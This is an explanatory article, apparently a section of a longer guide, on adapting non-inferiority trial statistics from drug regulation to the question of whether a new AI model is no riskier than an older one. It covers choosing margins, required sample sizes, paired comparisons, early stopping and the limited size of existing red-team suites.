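In the last row, the new model would need a failure rate of about 1.7% to cause no more harm than the old one. A better model could easily end up in that row, because people use it more and its unsafe answers are more useful to criminals. It is debatable whether the extra use should count against the new model, since total harm in the world may fall if the new users come from a more dangerous competitor. A developer should therefore say whether "no riskier" means per use or in total.

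Yu and colleagues did a similar calculation for American teenagers who ask chatbots for mental-health advice. In scenarios about suicide attempts that cause injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The researchers still estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, because they assumed it had about 20 times as many conversations. The difference in burden is smaller than the difference in use, which implies that Claude Sonnet 5's responses fell further short on average. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about use, and the researchers present it as an illustration rather than a count of injured people.

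The formula summarizes a long chain of events. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break the risk of an AI-assisted attack into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that every step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Because data on these factors are scarce, they ask experts to estimate how a given benchmark score would change each one, then combine the estimates by simulation.

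A comparison of two models needs less than this, because any factor that is the same for both cancels out. Equal failure rates imply equal harm if all of the following hold:

- The test requests represent what people will ask each model in use.
- A response that the grader calls unsafe is equally useful to an attacker whichever model wrote it.
- The same number of people try to misuse each model, equally often.
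- Their attempts succeed equally often and do the same damage.

A jump in capability could break the last three together by attracting more attackers, giving them better instructions and letting them choose bigger targets, without changing the failure rate.

Even a low failure rate can matter at scale. Yu and colleagues used a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of copyright tests to estimate the legal damages for a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. They assumed that about 1% of queries were adversarial, that 0.2% of failures led to legal action, and that damages averaged $31,591. Multiplying these figures gives expected damages of about $14,000 a year, which they round to the order of $10,000. The estimate depends as much on the 0.2% as on the failure rate, but testing the model can't show how often failures lead to legal action.

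### One combined score or several endpoints

An evaluator who covers several areas of harm can combine them into one failure rate or give each its own endpoint. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 requests concern fraud and 100 concern weapons. The old model fails on 48 fraud requests and 2 weapons requests, and the new model fails on 43 and 12. The totals are still 50 and 55, but the failure rate on weapons has risen from 2% to 12%. A large enough test with these proportions would still pass the new model on the combined rate at a margin of 2 points.

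Weighting failures by severity would expose the problem. If a weapons failure is 20 times as bad as a fraud failure, the old model scores 48 + (2 × 20) = 88 and the new one scores 43 + (12 × 20) = 283. But whoever chooses the weight of 20 has to justify it. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels on principled grounds.

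How often users make each kind of request also matters. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests in a self-harm category and 4.9% in a hate category, about twice the rate. In a collection of real conversations, hate requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests, so the estimated exposure was about six times as high. An unweighted total would instead depend on how many prompts of each kind the benchmark's designers happened to write.

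Separate endpoints avoid the need for weights. If the new model must pass on every endpoint, an improvement on fraud cannot offset a deterioration on weapons. However, this lowers the test's power, since a model that is in fact no riskier has more chances to fail by bad luck. A sensible compromise is to give each of the gravest harms its own endpoint and combine the areas where people would accept worse results in one for better results in another.

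However the endpoints are arranged, a comparison can't cover a harm that the evaluator never measured. Researchers found the heart-failure problem in SAVOR-TIMI 53 only because they had recorded those hospital admissions anyway. AI evaluators can similarly keep full transcripts, so that someone can later grade them for a different harm. But transcripts won't reveal a harmful behaviour that none of the test requests provoked. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen risks.

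### A complete estimand for the running example

To assess fraud and weapons separately, the evaluator in the running example could use all 1,000 requests for fraud and write a second estimand for weapons. The fraud estimand might read as follows.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Treatments | The new and old chat assistants as customers receive them: a fixed model version, system prompt and content filters, the default reasoning budget, and no web access or other tools |
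| Population | English-language requests for help with fraud from adults without specialist skills, in the proportions found in last year's conversations, including users who rephrase up to three times after a refusal |
| Outcome | Whether any response in the conversation gives usable help with the fraud, as judged by graders who do not know which model wrote it |
| Refusals and filtered responses | Safe, unless the user obtains usable help after rephrasing |
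| Timeouts that customers would also meet | Unsafe if the model had already given usable help, otherwise safe |
| Crashes of the test equipment | Rerun until the conversation finishes |
| Summary measure | Failure rate of the new assistant minus that of the old one, in percentage points |

The evaluator then tests whether this difference is below 2 points. Disputed grades and unfinished runs are missing data, so the evaluator also plans a worst-case check that counts them as unsafe for the new assistant and safe for the old one. If the developer gives the new assistant web access before launch, the treatment has changed, and the evaluator must amend the estimand and run the comparison again.

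## How much worse may the new model be and still pass?

Nothing in the mathematics of a non-inferiority test tells the evaluator in the running example to choose a margin of 2 percentage points instead of 1 or 5. Drug researchers start from what the existing drug achieves and then ask how much of it patients can afford to lose. The FDA calls these quantities M1 and M2:

- M1 is the existing drug's entire effect compared with a placebo, as researchers assume it to be in the new trial.
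- M2 is the largest loss of effect, compared with the existing drug, that would be clinically acceptable.

Researchers estimate M1 from older trials against placebo. To be cautious, they usually use the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for the effect, not the best estimate. If a new drug is worse than the existing one by less than M1, it must still be better than a placebo, provided the existing drug works as well now as it did in those trials (the constancy assumption). M2 is a matter of judgement, but it can't exceed M1, because a drug that lost more than the whole effect would be worse than a placebo.

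The FDA used both quantities to assess reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In pooled trials, the older drug streptokinase had cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower limit of that estimate, 2.1 points, became M1. Reviewers decided that a new drug should keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The INJECT trial ruled out an increase in mortality of that size, and the FDA approved reteplase.

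The European Medicines Agency gives a simpler example in its draft guideline. Suppose the 95% interval for the existing drug's advantage over placebo runs from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. With a margin of 4, a drug that passes keeps at least (10 − 4) / 10 = 60% of the effect. The agency says this holds "under ideal circumstances". If the existing drug has become less effective since the old trials, the new drug may still beat a placebo because the margin was set to preserve that 60%.

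### Why a fraction of the effect cannot justify a margin

An AI model's safeguards can be treated as the existing drug, and the same model without them can be treated as the placebo. Suppose a model complies with 80% of harmful requests without its safeguards and 5% with them, so the safeguards' effect is 75 percentage points. With 1,000 requests in each condition, the lower limit of the 95% interval for that effect is about 72 points, so M1 is 72 points.

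If the new model had to preserve 60% of this effect, it could lose 40% of the 72 points, or about 29 points. It could then comply with almost 34% of harmful requests, nearly seven times as many as the old model, and still pass. To get a margin of 2 points, the evaluator would have to require the new model to preserve 97% of the effect, and the only reason to choose 97% would be that it gives that margin.

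The European Medicines Agency rejects this way of justifying a margin when the aim is to compare a new drug with the existing one. A large effect from the existing drug does not mean that patients can accept a large loss. The FDA likewise says that a large difference between treated and untreated patients may call for a stricter M2. In antibiotic trials, where the drugs have very large effects, researchers commonly choose a margin of 10 to 15 percentage points directly instead of taking a fraction of M1.

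Some researchers use a synthesis method, which combines the old and new trials in one calculation and tests whether the new drug keeps a stated fraction of the old drug's effect. It needs fewer patients than the fixed-margin method because it makes a smaller allowance for uncertainty in the old trials. But the researchers specify only the fraction, not a margin in deaths or cures, so the European agency points out that they cannot justify the loss of effect on clinical grounds.

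M1 is still useful to an AI evaluator as an upper limit on the margin. Suppose the old model complies with 6% of some type of request without safeguards and 5% with them. A margin of 2 points is then larger than the safeguards' whole effect, and a new model with no safeguards could pass.

EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, wanted to drop M2. In its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft guidance, it argued that ruling out M1 should be enough to show that a drug works, and called the choice of a fraction subjective and often poorly understood. That is reasonable if the question is whether a drug is better than nothing. But ruling out M1 would show only that a new model's safeguards have some effect, so a developer cannot rely on it to claim that the new model is no riskier than the old one.

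### Percentage points or ratios

A margin of 2 percentage points allows a failure rate of 5% to rise to 7%, an increase of 40%. If the old model fails on only 0.1% of requests, the same margin allows the rate to rise to 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. A ratio margin of 1.4 would also allow a rise from 5% to 7%, but it would allow the 0.1% rate to rise only to 0.14%.

| Old model's failure rate | Limit with a margin of 2 points | Limit with a ratio of 1.4 | Extra failures per million requests, 2 points | Extra failures per million requests, ratio of 1.4 |
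|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 70% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 5% | 7% | 7% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 3% | 1.4% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.14% | 20,000 | 400 |

A margin of 2 percentage points permits up to 20,000 extra failures per million requests, whatever the old model's failure rate was. Using the same margin for every type of failure makes sense if each type does about the same harm. But developers usually push a failure rate down to 0.1% because the harm is grave, and 20,000 extra failures per million requests may then be intolerable.

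The FDA moved from percentage points to ratios for clot-dissolving drugs because mortality in the placebo groups was falling. Even if streptokinase still prevented the same share of deaths, it would now prevent fewer than 2.1 deaths per 100 patients. The FDA therefore used relative risk for the next drug, tenecteplase. The comparator, alteplase, cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 times the risk on placebo, a reduction of 0.22. Tenecteplase had to keep half of that reduction, so its risk could be at most 0.89 times the placebo risk. Dividing 0.89 by 0.78 gives a margin of 1.14 for the ratio of the risk on tenecteplase to the risk on alteplase. The upper limit for this ratio in the trial was 1.104, so tenecteplase passed.

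AI developers face a similar problem when failure rates fall from one generation of models to the next. A 2-point margin is a tenth of the old model's failure rate if it fails on 20% of requests, but equal to the whole rate if it fails on 2%. But a margin set as a ratio is lax when the old model is bad, as the first row of the table shows, and when failure rates are very low, an evaluator needs an enormous number of requests to rule out a small relative increase. An evaluator can set both kinds of margin and require the new model to meet the stricter one.

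People also judge a risk differently depending on whether it is stated in relative or absolute terms. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, cite a study in which 60% of patients chose a medicine when they saw its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they saw it in absolute terms. They prefer absolute figures, because a relative increase can make a small risk look large. But an AI developer has an incentive to report only the absolute figure, because "less than 2 points worse" sounds milder than "less than 40% worse", so it is safer to publish both.

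### Working back from a tolerable harm

The European Medicines Agency recommends relating a margin to outcomes that matter to patients. It advises companies to cite trials in which a difference of a given size was clinically irrelevant, and to consult experts or patient representatives where such evidence is limited. The FDA generally expects a stricter M2 when treatment failure has an irreversible outcome, such as death.

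An AI developer can follow this advice by stating how much extra harm would be tolerable and dividing it by the number of requests. Suppose users make a million requests for help with fraud each month, and this number will not change. If the most anyone could justify is 2,000 extra usable answers a month, the margin is 0.2 points. A margin of 2 points would allow 20,000 extra answers, a number few developers would want to state openly as tolerable. For weapons, the tolerable number might be one extra usable answer a month among 10,000 requests, which gives a margin of 0.01 points.

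The developer may find that no affordable test can rule out an increase of 0.01 points. Companies in this position often choose a margin because their trial can achieve it. The European agency warns against this and says they should instead acknowledge that they cannot demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard. The FDA is more lenient and lets companies take feasible trial sizes into account. It says that large cardiovascular trials seldom set M2 below half the effect, even where a smaller M2 would be clinically reasonable, because the trial would become too large to run.

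The Italian National Bioethics Committee's *Bioethical Problems in clinical experimentation with non-inferiority plan* (2009) describes an extreme case, the COMPASS trial, which compared the clot-dissolving drug saruplase with streptokinase. The trial's designers expected about 70 deaths per 1,000 patients and would have called saruplase equivalent even with 35 more per 1,000. This margin let them enroll about 3,000 patients, while three trials that tested whether a rival type of drug was superior to streptokinase had needed more than 90,000.

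Researchers often leave a margin unexplained, even when it is not extreme. Willems and colleagues looked at the protocols of non-inferiority trials that count deaths, and found only one that justified its margin on clinical grounds. The others cited earlier trials with the same margin or gave no reason. Willems and colleagues suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name, and say the inferiority should be acceptable to patients, together with research ethics committees. *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs* (Morlock, Rose and Powers, 2023) notes that international guidance already calls for margins that are acceptable to patients, but that investigators, drug companies and regulators routinely choose them.

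The question is harder for an AI model because many of the people at risk are not its users. Someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model, and had no chance to refuse the extra risk. The developer profits from an early release, so it has an interest in a wide margin. A regulator or an independent panel that includes people exposed to the harm would have a better claim to set the margin, though the panel would need the developer's data on how people use the model.

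A margin can also be too narrow. PROFID-EHRA, a trial involving Willems and colleagues, tests whether some heart patients can safely do without an implanted defibrillator now that drug treatment has improved. A very narrow margin would favour the implant manufacturers and expose patients to complications they might have avoided. Similarly, if the margin is so narrow that no new model can pass, an AI developer has to keep the old one in service, with any faults the new one would have fixed.

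### Why the margin must come before the data

A developer that has seen the upper limit can always set the margin just above it, which makes the 2.5% error rate meaningless. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages any later change to the margin, since even a company with honest reasons would find it hard to prove that the results did not influence the change.

The choice of margin can determine whether a result passes. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) studied AI agents that pass each other their internal memory instead of text. They tested whether an agent became less accurate when it received the memory from the wrong question. The system's developers had claimed a gain of 2.8%, so Cheng and colleagues set an equivalence margin of 2.8 points before unblinding any results. On a set of medical questions, the difference in accuracy was 0.4 points,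 with a 90% interval from −1.3 to +2.1. That interval is within their margin, but not within the 1-point margin that another team declared for a similar audit of the same system.

Researchers who compared scaffolds likewise preregistered a margin of 2 points. Cheng and colleagues could take their margin from the claim they were auditing, but a safety evaluator can't do the same, because a developer's claimed gain in accuracy doesn't establish how much harm is tolerable.

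In *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, Koobs and Koning (2026) propose that researchers fix only the error rate in advance, not the margin, and then report the smallest worsening that the data rule out at that rate. They argue that researchers can rarely justify a margin objectively, and that an error guarantee tied to an arbitrary margin is of little use. In a non-inferiority comparison, their "data-dependent margin" is the upper confidence limit, which in the running example is about 2.5 points at an error rate of 2.5%.

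This guarantees that the reported bound lies above the true difference in at least 97.5% of experiments. Koobs and Koning show that the guarantee carries over to decisions, as long as the loss never shrinks as the new model gets worse. The developer can work out the loss from each option (releasing the model, delaying it, limiting access) if the new model were worse by 2.5 points. The true loss from the chosen option will exceed that figure in at most 2.5% of experiments, even if the developer chose the option after seeing the data. A pass or fail at a fixed margin gives a decision-maker all the relevant information only if the loss jumps at exactly that margin and is flat on either side. Koobs and Koning think this is rare, because otherwise researchers would find margins easier to choose.

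Earlier statisticians accepted such bounds only for exploration. Koobs and Koning report two objections. Ng argued in 2003 that an identical second experiment would have only an even chance of ruling out the bound found in the first. Campbell and Gustafson observed in 2021 that researchers who test against a bound taken from their own data will always reject the null hypothesis. Koobs and Koning reply that they are not offering a test, and that the reported number should be judged by how useful it is to someone making a decision.

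Reporting only a bound on how much worse the new model may be, without a margin, doesn't determine whether the model passes. A developer that obtains a bound of 2.5 points can simply declare 2.5 points tolerable. Because releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision that affects other people, someone should still fix a margin beforehand. The developer can also publish the bound, so that readers who would have chosen a different margin can apply their own.

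The data-dependent margin still needs an error rate fixed in advance, but Koobs and Koning also offer a version based on e-values that lets you choose the rate after seeing the data. An e-value measures the evidence against a hypothesis and averages at most 1 when the hypothesis is true, so it is then rarely large. You can get an e-value by comparing how well two hypotheses explain the data. In the running example, the observed difference of 0.5 points is about 20 times as likely if the models are equal as if the new one is worse by 3 points. An e-value of 20 corresponds to an error rate of 1/20, so the bound at 5% is 3 points. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, again treating the two sets of responses as independent.

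| Error rate | Bound if the evaluator fixed the rate in advance | Bound if the evaluator may choose the rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2.5 points | 3.3 points |
| 5% | 2.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

This freedom worsens the result by almost one point here and also weakens the guarantee. The guarantee holds only on average over the rates the evaluator might choose, so the true error rate can be higher than stated for some choices if it is lower for others. But evaluators can combine independent evaluations by multiplying their e-values.

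### The objection that any margin permits harm

Some critics reject margins of any size. Garattini and Bertele' (2007) argued in *Non-inferiority trials are unethical because they disregard patients' interests* that these trials ask patients to accept some harm without the prospect of a better result on the main outcome. Garattini later drafted an opinion for the National Bioethics Committee, which approved it unanimously. The opinion gives the example of a new drug with serious events in 7% of patients, compared with 5% on the existing drug. With a margin of 7.5 points, the new drug could count as non-inferior despite 20 more deaths or other serious events per 1,000 patients. The committee doubted that many patients would take part if the consent form explained this clearly.

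One reply is that a trial cannot prove two treatments exactly equal. With a margin of zero, the trial would have to show that the new treatment is superior, so an equally good treatment has a fair chance of passing only if the margin is above zero.

A model that passes with a positive margin is not necessarily worse than the old one, and how much real harm the margin allows depends on the size of the test. With 1,000 requests per model and a margin of 2 points, the new model in the running example would pass only if it failed on 50 requests or fewer, no more than the old model did. Most of the margin is needed to allow for chance. With 40,000 requests per model, much less of it is needed for that, and a new model that failed on 6.6% of requests would pass. The ethical objection is therefore stronger against large tests, and an evaluator planning a large test should set a tighter margin before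 running it.

Another reply is that patients may gain something else in exchange. Nunn, Meredith and colleagues argued in *The ethics of non-inferiority trials* (2008) that Garattini and Bertele' had ignored the trade between a small possible loss of efficacy and benefits such as fewer side effects or lower cost. Willems and colleagues agree, and consider it patronizing to assume, without asking, that patients would never accept a slightly higher risk of death for a better life. The European consensus statement *Pragmatic Trial Design to Compare Real-world Effectiveness of Different Treatments* (2024) accepts the trade but considers a non-inferiority trial unethical if the new treatment offers no such benefit.

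The National Bioethics Committee was not persuaded. It argued that if a drug is supposed to be safer, the company should run a trial to show that it is. If a weekly dose helps patients keep to their treatment, their health should improve, and the company can also test for that. Bertele', Banzi and colleagues (2019) added that companies claim these advantages but often do not prove them. *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials* (2019) provides evidence for this. It examined 23 cancer drug trials that measured survival, and a substantial fraction offered none of the benefits that could have justified the design.

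The European Medicines Agency's rule answers much of this criticism. A company may not justify a wider margin by the other advantages it expects the drug to have. It should name those advantages in the protocol and demonstrate them, for example with a separate endpoint on which the new drug must be superior. Regulators can then weigh them against any loss.

The same rule would suit AI developers, who can usually point to something the new model does better. Testing a model on stored requests harms no patients, so the objection applies to releasing the model, not to testing it. But the trade is harder to defend than in medicine, where the patient who bears the extra risk also receives the benefit. If a new model writes better code but helps slightly more often with fraud, its customers gain and fraud victims lose. A demonstrated reduction in some other harm, such as help with weapons, would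 be a stronger reason to accept that loss than better code. The decision would also have to account for later releases, since each new margin can permit a further loss.

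## How many test cases does the claim need?

If we treat the two sets of responses in the running example as independent, 1,000 requests per model are too few for a margin of 2 percentage points. Even if both models truly failed on 5% of requests, the new one would pass only about 54% of the time. An evaluator therefore needs to calculate the number of requests before the test, using the expected failure rates, the margin and the desired power.

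Call the standard error of the observed difference SE. The new model passes if the observed difference is below M − 1.96 × SE. When the models are equally safe, the observed difference falls below 1.28 × SE in 90% of experiments. The power is therefore 90% when these two boundaries coincide:

M − 1.96 × SE = 1.28 × SE, so SE = M / 3.24.

A margin of 2 points requires a standard error of about 0.62 points, whereas 1,000 requests per model give almost 1 point. For two independent samples of n cases with the same true failure rate p, the standard error is √(2p(1 − p) / n). Solving for n gives the number of cases per model:

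n = 2 × 3.24² × p(1 − p) / M² ≈ 21 × p(1 − p) / M².

| True failure rate of both models | Margin, in points | Cases per model | Expected failures per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 5% | 1 | 10,000 | 500 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 8,300 | 83 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 84,000 | 84 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases. In the last two rows the margin is half the failure rate, and a tenfold fall in the rate requires about ten times as many cases. A developer can run 84,000 short chat requests fairly cheaply, but not 84,000 coding tasks that each take an agent several hours.

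The formula assumes that the models are equally safe. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to non-inferiority trials, calls this the usual assumption and notes that the required sample is much smaller if the new treatment is slightly better. If the old model's true rate is 5% and the new one's is 4.5%, about 1,500 cases per model are enough for a margin of 2 points. If the new model's rate is 5.5%, the evaluator needs about 4,600 per model. A developer might therefore justify a small test by predicting an improvement. If the prediction is wrong, a good model is more likely to fail, but the risk of passing a dangerous one stays at 2.5%.

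*Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a similar formula for rates that are not close to 0% or 100%. The formula assumes the observed difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when an evaluator expects only a handful of failures.

### Comparing the models request by request

Both models in the running example answered the same 1,000 requests, so the evaluator can run a paired comparison. Suppose both models failed on 25 requests, only the old model failed on another 25, and only the new model failed on another 30.

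| | Old model fails | Old model is safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model fails | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| New model is safe | 25 | 920 | 945 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The difference in failure rates depends only on the 55 requests where the models disagree. Write b for the number that only the new model failed and c for the number that only the old model failed. The observed difference is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

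√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(55 − 0.025) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0074, or 0.74 points.

The upper limit is 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.74 = 1.95 points, compared with 2.45 points for independent samples. The limit is now below the margin, so the new model passes with the same 55 failures.

Pairing helps because some requests are hard for both models. If the models failed independently, they would disagree on about 100 requests instead of 55. Pairing removes the noise that differences in difficulty between requests add to a comparison of totals.

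To plan a paired test, the evaluator needs s, the share of requests on which the models will disagree. For equally safe models and 90% power, the number of pairs is

n = 3.24² × s / M² ≈ 10.5 × s / M².

With s at 5.5% and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 1,450 pairs, compared with 2,500 requests per model for independent samples. The evaluator rarely knows s in advance but can estimate it from a small pilot test. Because s can't exceed the sum of the two failure rates, which is 10% if each model fails on 5% of requests, about 2,600 pairs would be enough in the worst case.

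The pass in the running example is very narrow and depends on how the evaluator calculates the interval. The formula above estimates the standard error from the observed counts. *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) proposed a score interval instead, which calculates the standard error separately for each possible true difference, assuming that difference is correct. On these counts, the score interval's upper limit is about 2.01 points, so the new model fails.

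*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching score test as the standard for planning paired studies. The evaluator would need about 1,540 pairs by that method. The evaluator has to name both the method and the margin in the plan, because here the choice between two respectable methods determines the verdict.

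Hengelbrock and colleagues also show how to use incomplete pairs, such as requests that one model answered and the other did not. In their simulations, including these cases raised power and narrowed the interval. But they assumed that whether a result is missing doesn't depend on what it would have been, so their method doesn't suit tests where crashes mostly remove unsafe answers.

### When the margin is a ratio

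With a ratio margin, the number of failures matters more than the number of cases. When failures are rare, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/x + 1/y), where x and y are the two models' failure counts. If D is the total number of failures and each model has half of them, this equals √(4/D). Setting it equal to ln(R) / 3.24, where R is the margin, gives

D = 4 × 3.24² / (ln R)² ≈ 42 / (ln R)².

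The evaluator needs about 122 failures for a margin of 1.8, one of the limits the FDA set for diabetes drugs, and about 611 for the stricter limit of 1.3. If each model fails on 0.1% of cases, collecting 611 failures takes about 611,000 test cases, or about 305,000 per model.

The number of test cases depends on whether the margin is expressed as a difference or a ratio, even when both allow the same worst acceptable rate. *Choosing and changing the analysis scale in non-inferiority trials* (Li, Quartagno and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a fertility trial called INES, whose planners expected a success rate of 40% and would accept 27.5%. The trial needed 190 couples per group with that limit expressed as a difference, 133 as a ratio of success rates and 235 as a ratio of failure rates. If an AI model fails on 5% of requests and its replacement may fail on up to 7%, the test needs about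 2,500 requests per model with the margin expressed as a difference of 2 percentage points, and about 3,500 with it expressed as a failure ratio of 1.4.

The choice of scale can also change the result. One of the INES treatments passed on the ratio of success rates but failed on the difference and on the ratio of failure rates. A new AI model could pass the same way if its developer reports the ratio of safe-response rates, so the evaluator also has to choose the scale beforehand.

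### What zero failures rule out

A model with a true failure rate p passes n independent cases without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1% and n is 300, this probability is about 5%. A clean result on 300 cases therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of up to about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit. For the stricter 2.5% error rate of a non-inferiority test, the 3 becomes 3.7, and the limit for 300 cases rises to about 1.2%.

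If both models get through the same 300 cases without failing, the ordinary paired formula breaks down. With b and c both zero, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, as if the evaluator had proved the models identical. Tango's method gives a sensible upper limit for this case:

1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 303.84, or about 1.3 points.

The new model would pass at a margin of 2 points, but not at 1. This formula also gives the smallest test that any model could pass. Even if neither model fails any case, the evaluator needs 189 pairs for a margin of 2 points and about 7,700 for a margin of 0.05 points.

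The simpler methods can also mislead when there are a few failures. Tango simulated 10,000 trials for each of several designs with 30, 50 or 80 pairs and a true difference at the margin of 10 points. The tests should have passed the new treatment 5% of the time, and his score test passed it between 3.6% and 5.3% of the time. Two simpler tests passed it up to 18.7% of the time with 30 pairs and up to 8.7% with 80. They did worst when all the disagreements went against the new treatment, which for an AI model would mean adding failures and fixing none.

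An evaluator should therefore use the score interval for small paired tests. Score intervals also exist for two independent samples, and Li, Quartagno and colleagues used them to reanalyse INES. For a single model, the Clopper–Pearson interval works at any sample size because it calculates the probabilities of the counts directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve.

Developers often cite clean test results to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi evaluate this claim with a one-sided test. The evaluator must reject the null hypothesis that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above some threshold rate. They derive exact tests and power curves for any number of trials and successes. When they applied these to published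 evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities had too little statistical power at the thresholds their policy claims implied.

Their test compares one model with a fixed threshold, not a new model with an old one. Its result also applies only to the elicitation method the evaluator used. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't set an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because more training or a better scaffold may let it succeed on tasks it failed before. More trials with the same weak scaffold would narrow the interval but wouldn't rule out that possibility.

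### Stopping early

An evaluator may want to check the results as they come in and stop once the answer is clear. With an ordinary 95% interval, this raises the risk of passing an unacceptable model, because each check gives the model another chance to pass by luck. If the evaluator makes five evenly spaced checks and stops at the first pass, the risk of passing a model that is worse by exactly the margin rises from 2.5% to about 7%. Stopping early to reject a model does not add to this risk, but it lowers the power.

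Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez (2023), in *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis*, explain the usual remedies, which require researchers to plan their looks in the protocol and enlarge the sample. Pocock's method uses the same stricter boundary at every look. With five looks, the boundary rises from 1.96 to about 2.41, and the sample grows from the planned 1,450 pairs to at most 1,750. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a boundary of about 4.56 and relaxes it to 2.04 by the last look. It needs at most about 1,490 pairs but rarely allows a very early pass.

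Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which lets the evaluator decide after each trial whether to stop. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a model that succeeds at a dangerous task 1% of the time from one that succeeds 0.1% of the time, with a 2.5% error rate and 90% power. After each trial, they divide the probability of the results so far at a 0.1% success rate by their probability at a 1% success rate. Each trial without a success multiplies this ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator concludes that the rate is below 1% if the ratio reaches 36, and stops without reaching that conclusion if it falls to about 0.1.

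The test ends after 396 trials if there are no successes, and a single success adds about 250 more. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that the method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test when the capability is truly absent.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the probability that the next output contains a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. The limit holds at every step at once, so developers can check it as often as they like and keep testing until it falls below a chosen threshold. A limit designed for a fixed number of cases wouldn't justify this, because developers would tend to stop when chance had made it low. The method helps developers decide whether a list of endpoints is complete enough to start comparing two models, though it doesn't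 make the comparison itself.

### When the new model must pass in every area

Suppose an evaluator tests ten areas of harm and calls the new model "no riskier" only if it passes in all of them. Each test can keep its 2.5% error rate, even though researchers who run several tests usually lower it to offset the extra chances of error. If the new model is unacceptably worse on weapons, it can pass overall only by passing the weapons test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. Requiring it to pass the other nine tests as well can only make a false pass less likely.

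Requiring the new model to pass a separate test in each of ten areas lowers the overall power. If the new model is as safe as the old one in every area, each test has 90% power and the results are independent, the new model passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To restore the overall power to 90%, each test needs about 99% power. In an area with a 5% failure rate and a margin of 2 points, this takes about 4,300 cases per model instead of 2,500. If the results tend to rise and fall together, the overall power is higher than 35%, but an evaluator would need data showing that they do before relying on it.

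The developer needs a correction if it wants to publish a separate claim for each area that passes. Without one, if the new model is worse by exactly the margin in all ten areas, the chance of at least one false claim is about 22%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide corrections for claims about several capabilities, including the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. With ten areas, each test would have an error rate of 0.25%.

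Advice about these corrections depends on which hypothesis the test is meant to reject. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for measuring how much AI helps people to cause harm, recommends lenient corrections because strict ones can hide real risks. This suits what Hothorn calls a proof of hazard, but in a non-inferiority test a lenient correction would make it easier for a dangerous model to pass. The framework also asks for at least 95% power to detect the smallest harm of concern. A non-inferiority test provides the equivalent protection through its 2.5% error rate, whatever its sample size.

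### Existing test suites and rare harms

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the sizes of eight widely used evaluation suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts, with the sample sizes their conclusions would require. If one model causes harm on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the smallest suite would detect the improvement 14.9% of the time and the largest 59.3%. AdvBench, a well-known set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 22.6% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time (80% power) would take about 3,679 prompts per model at a one-sided error rate of 5%.

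Kaur's calculation is for a test of difference, but the suites are also too small for a non-inferiority test. With 2,100 prompts per model, independent samples and a failure rate of 1%, the smallest margin that gives 90% power is about 1 percentage point. With that margin, the evaluator could claim only that the failure rate had not doubled.

The suites work better for setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate, as long as the harm is fairly common. The table gives Kaur's figures for how many prompts it takes before a model with a given harm rate has less than a 5% chance of showing no failures.

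| True harm rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough for the first row, but none is large enough for the second. A model that causes harm on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to 520 prompts. The suites would need to be at least a hundred times larger to test for rare catastrophic harms.

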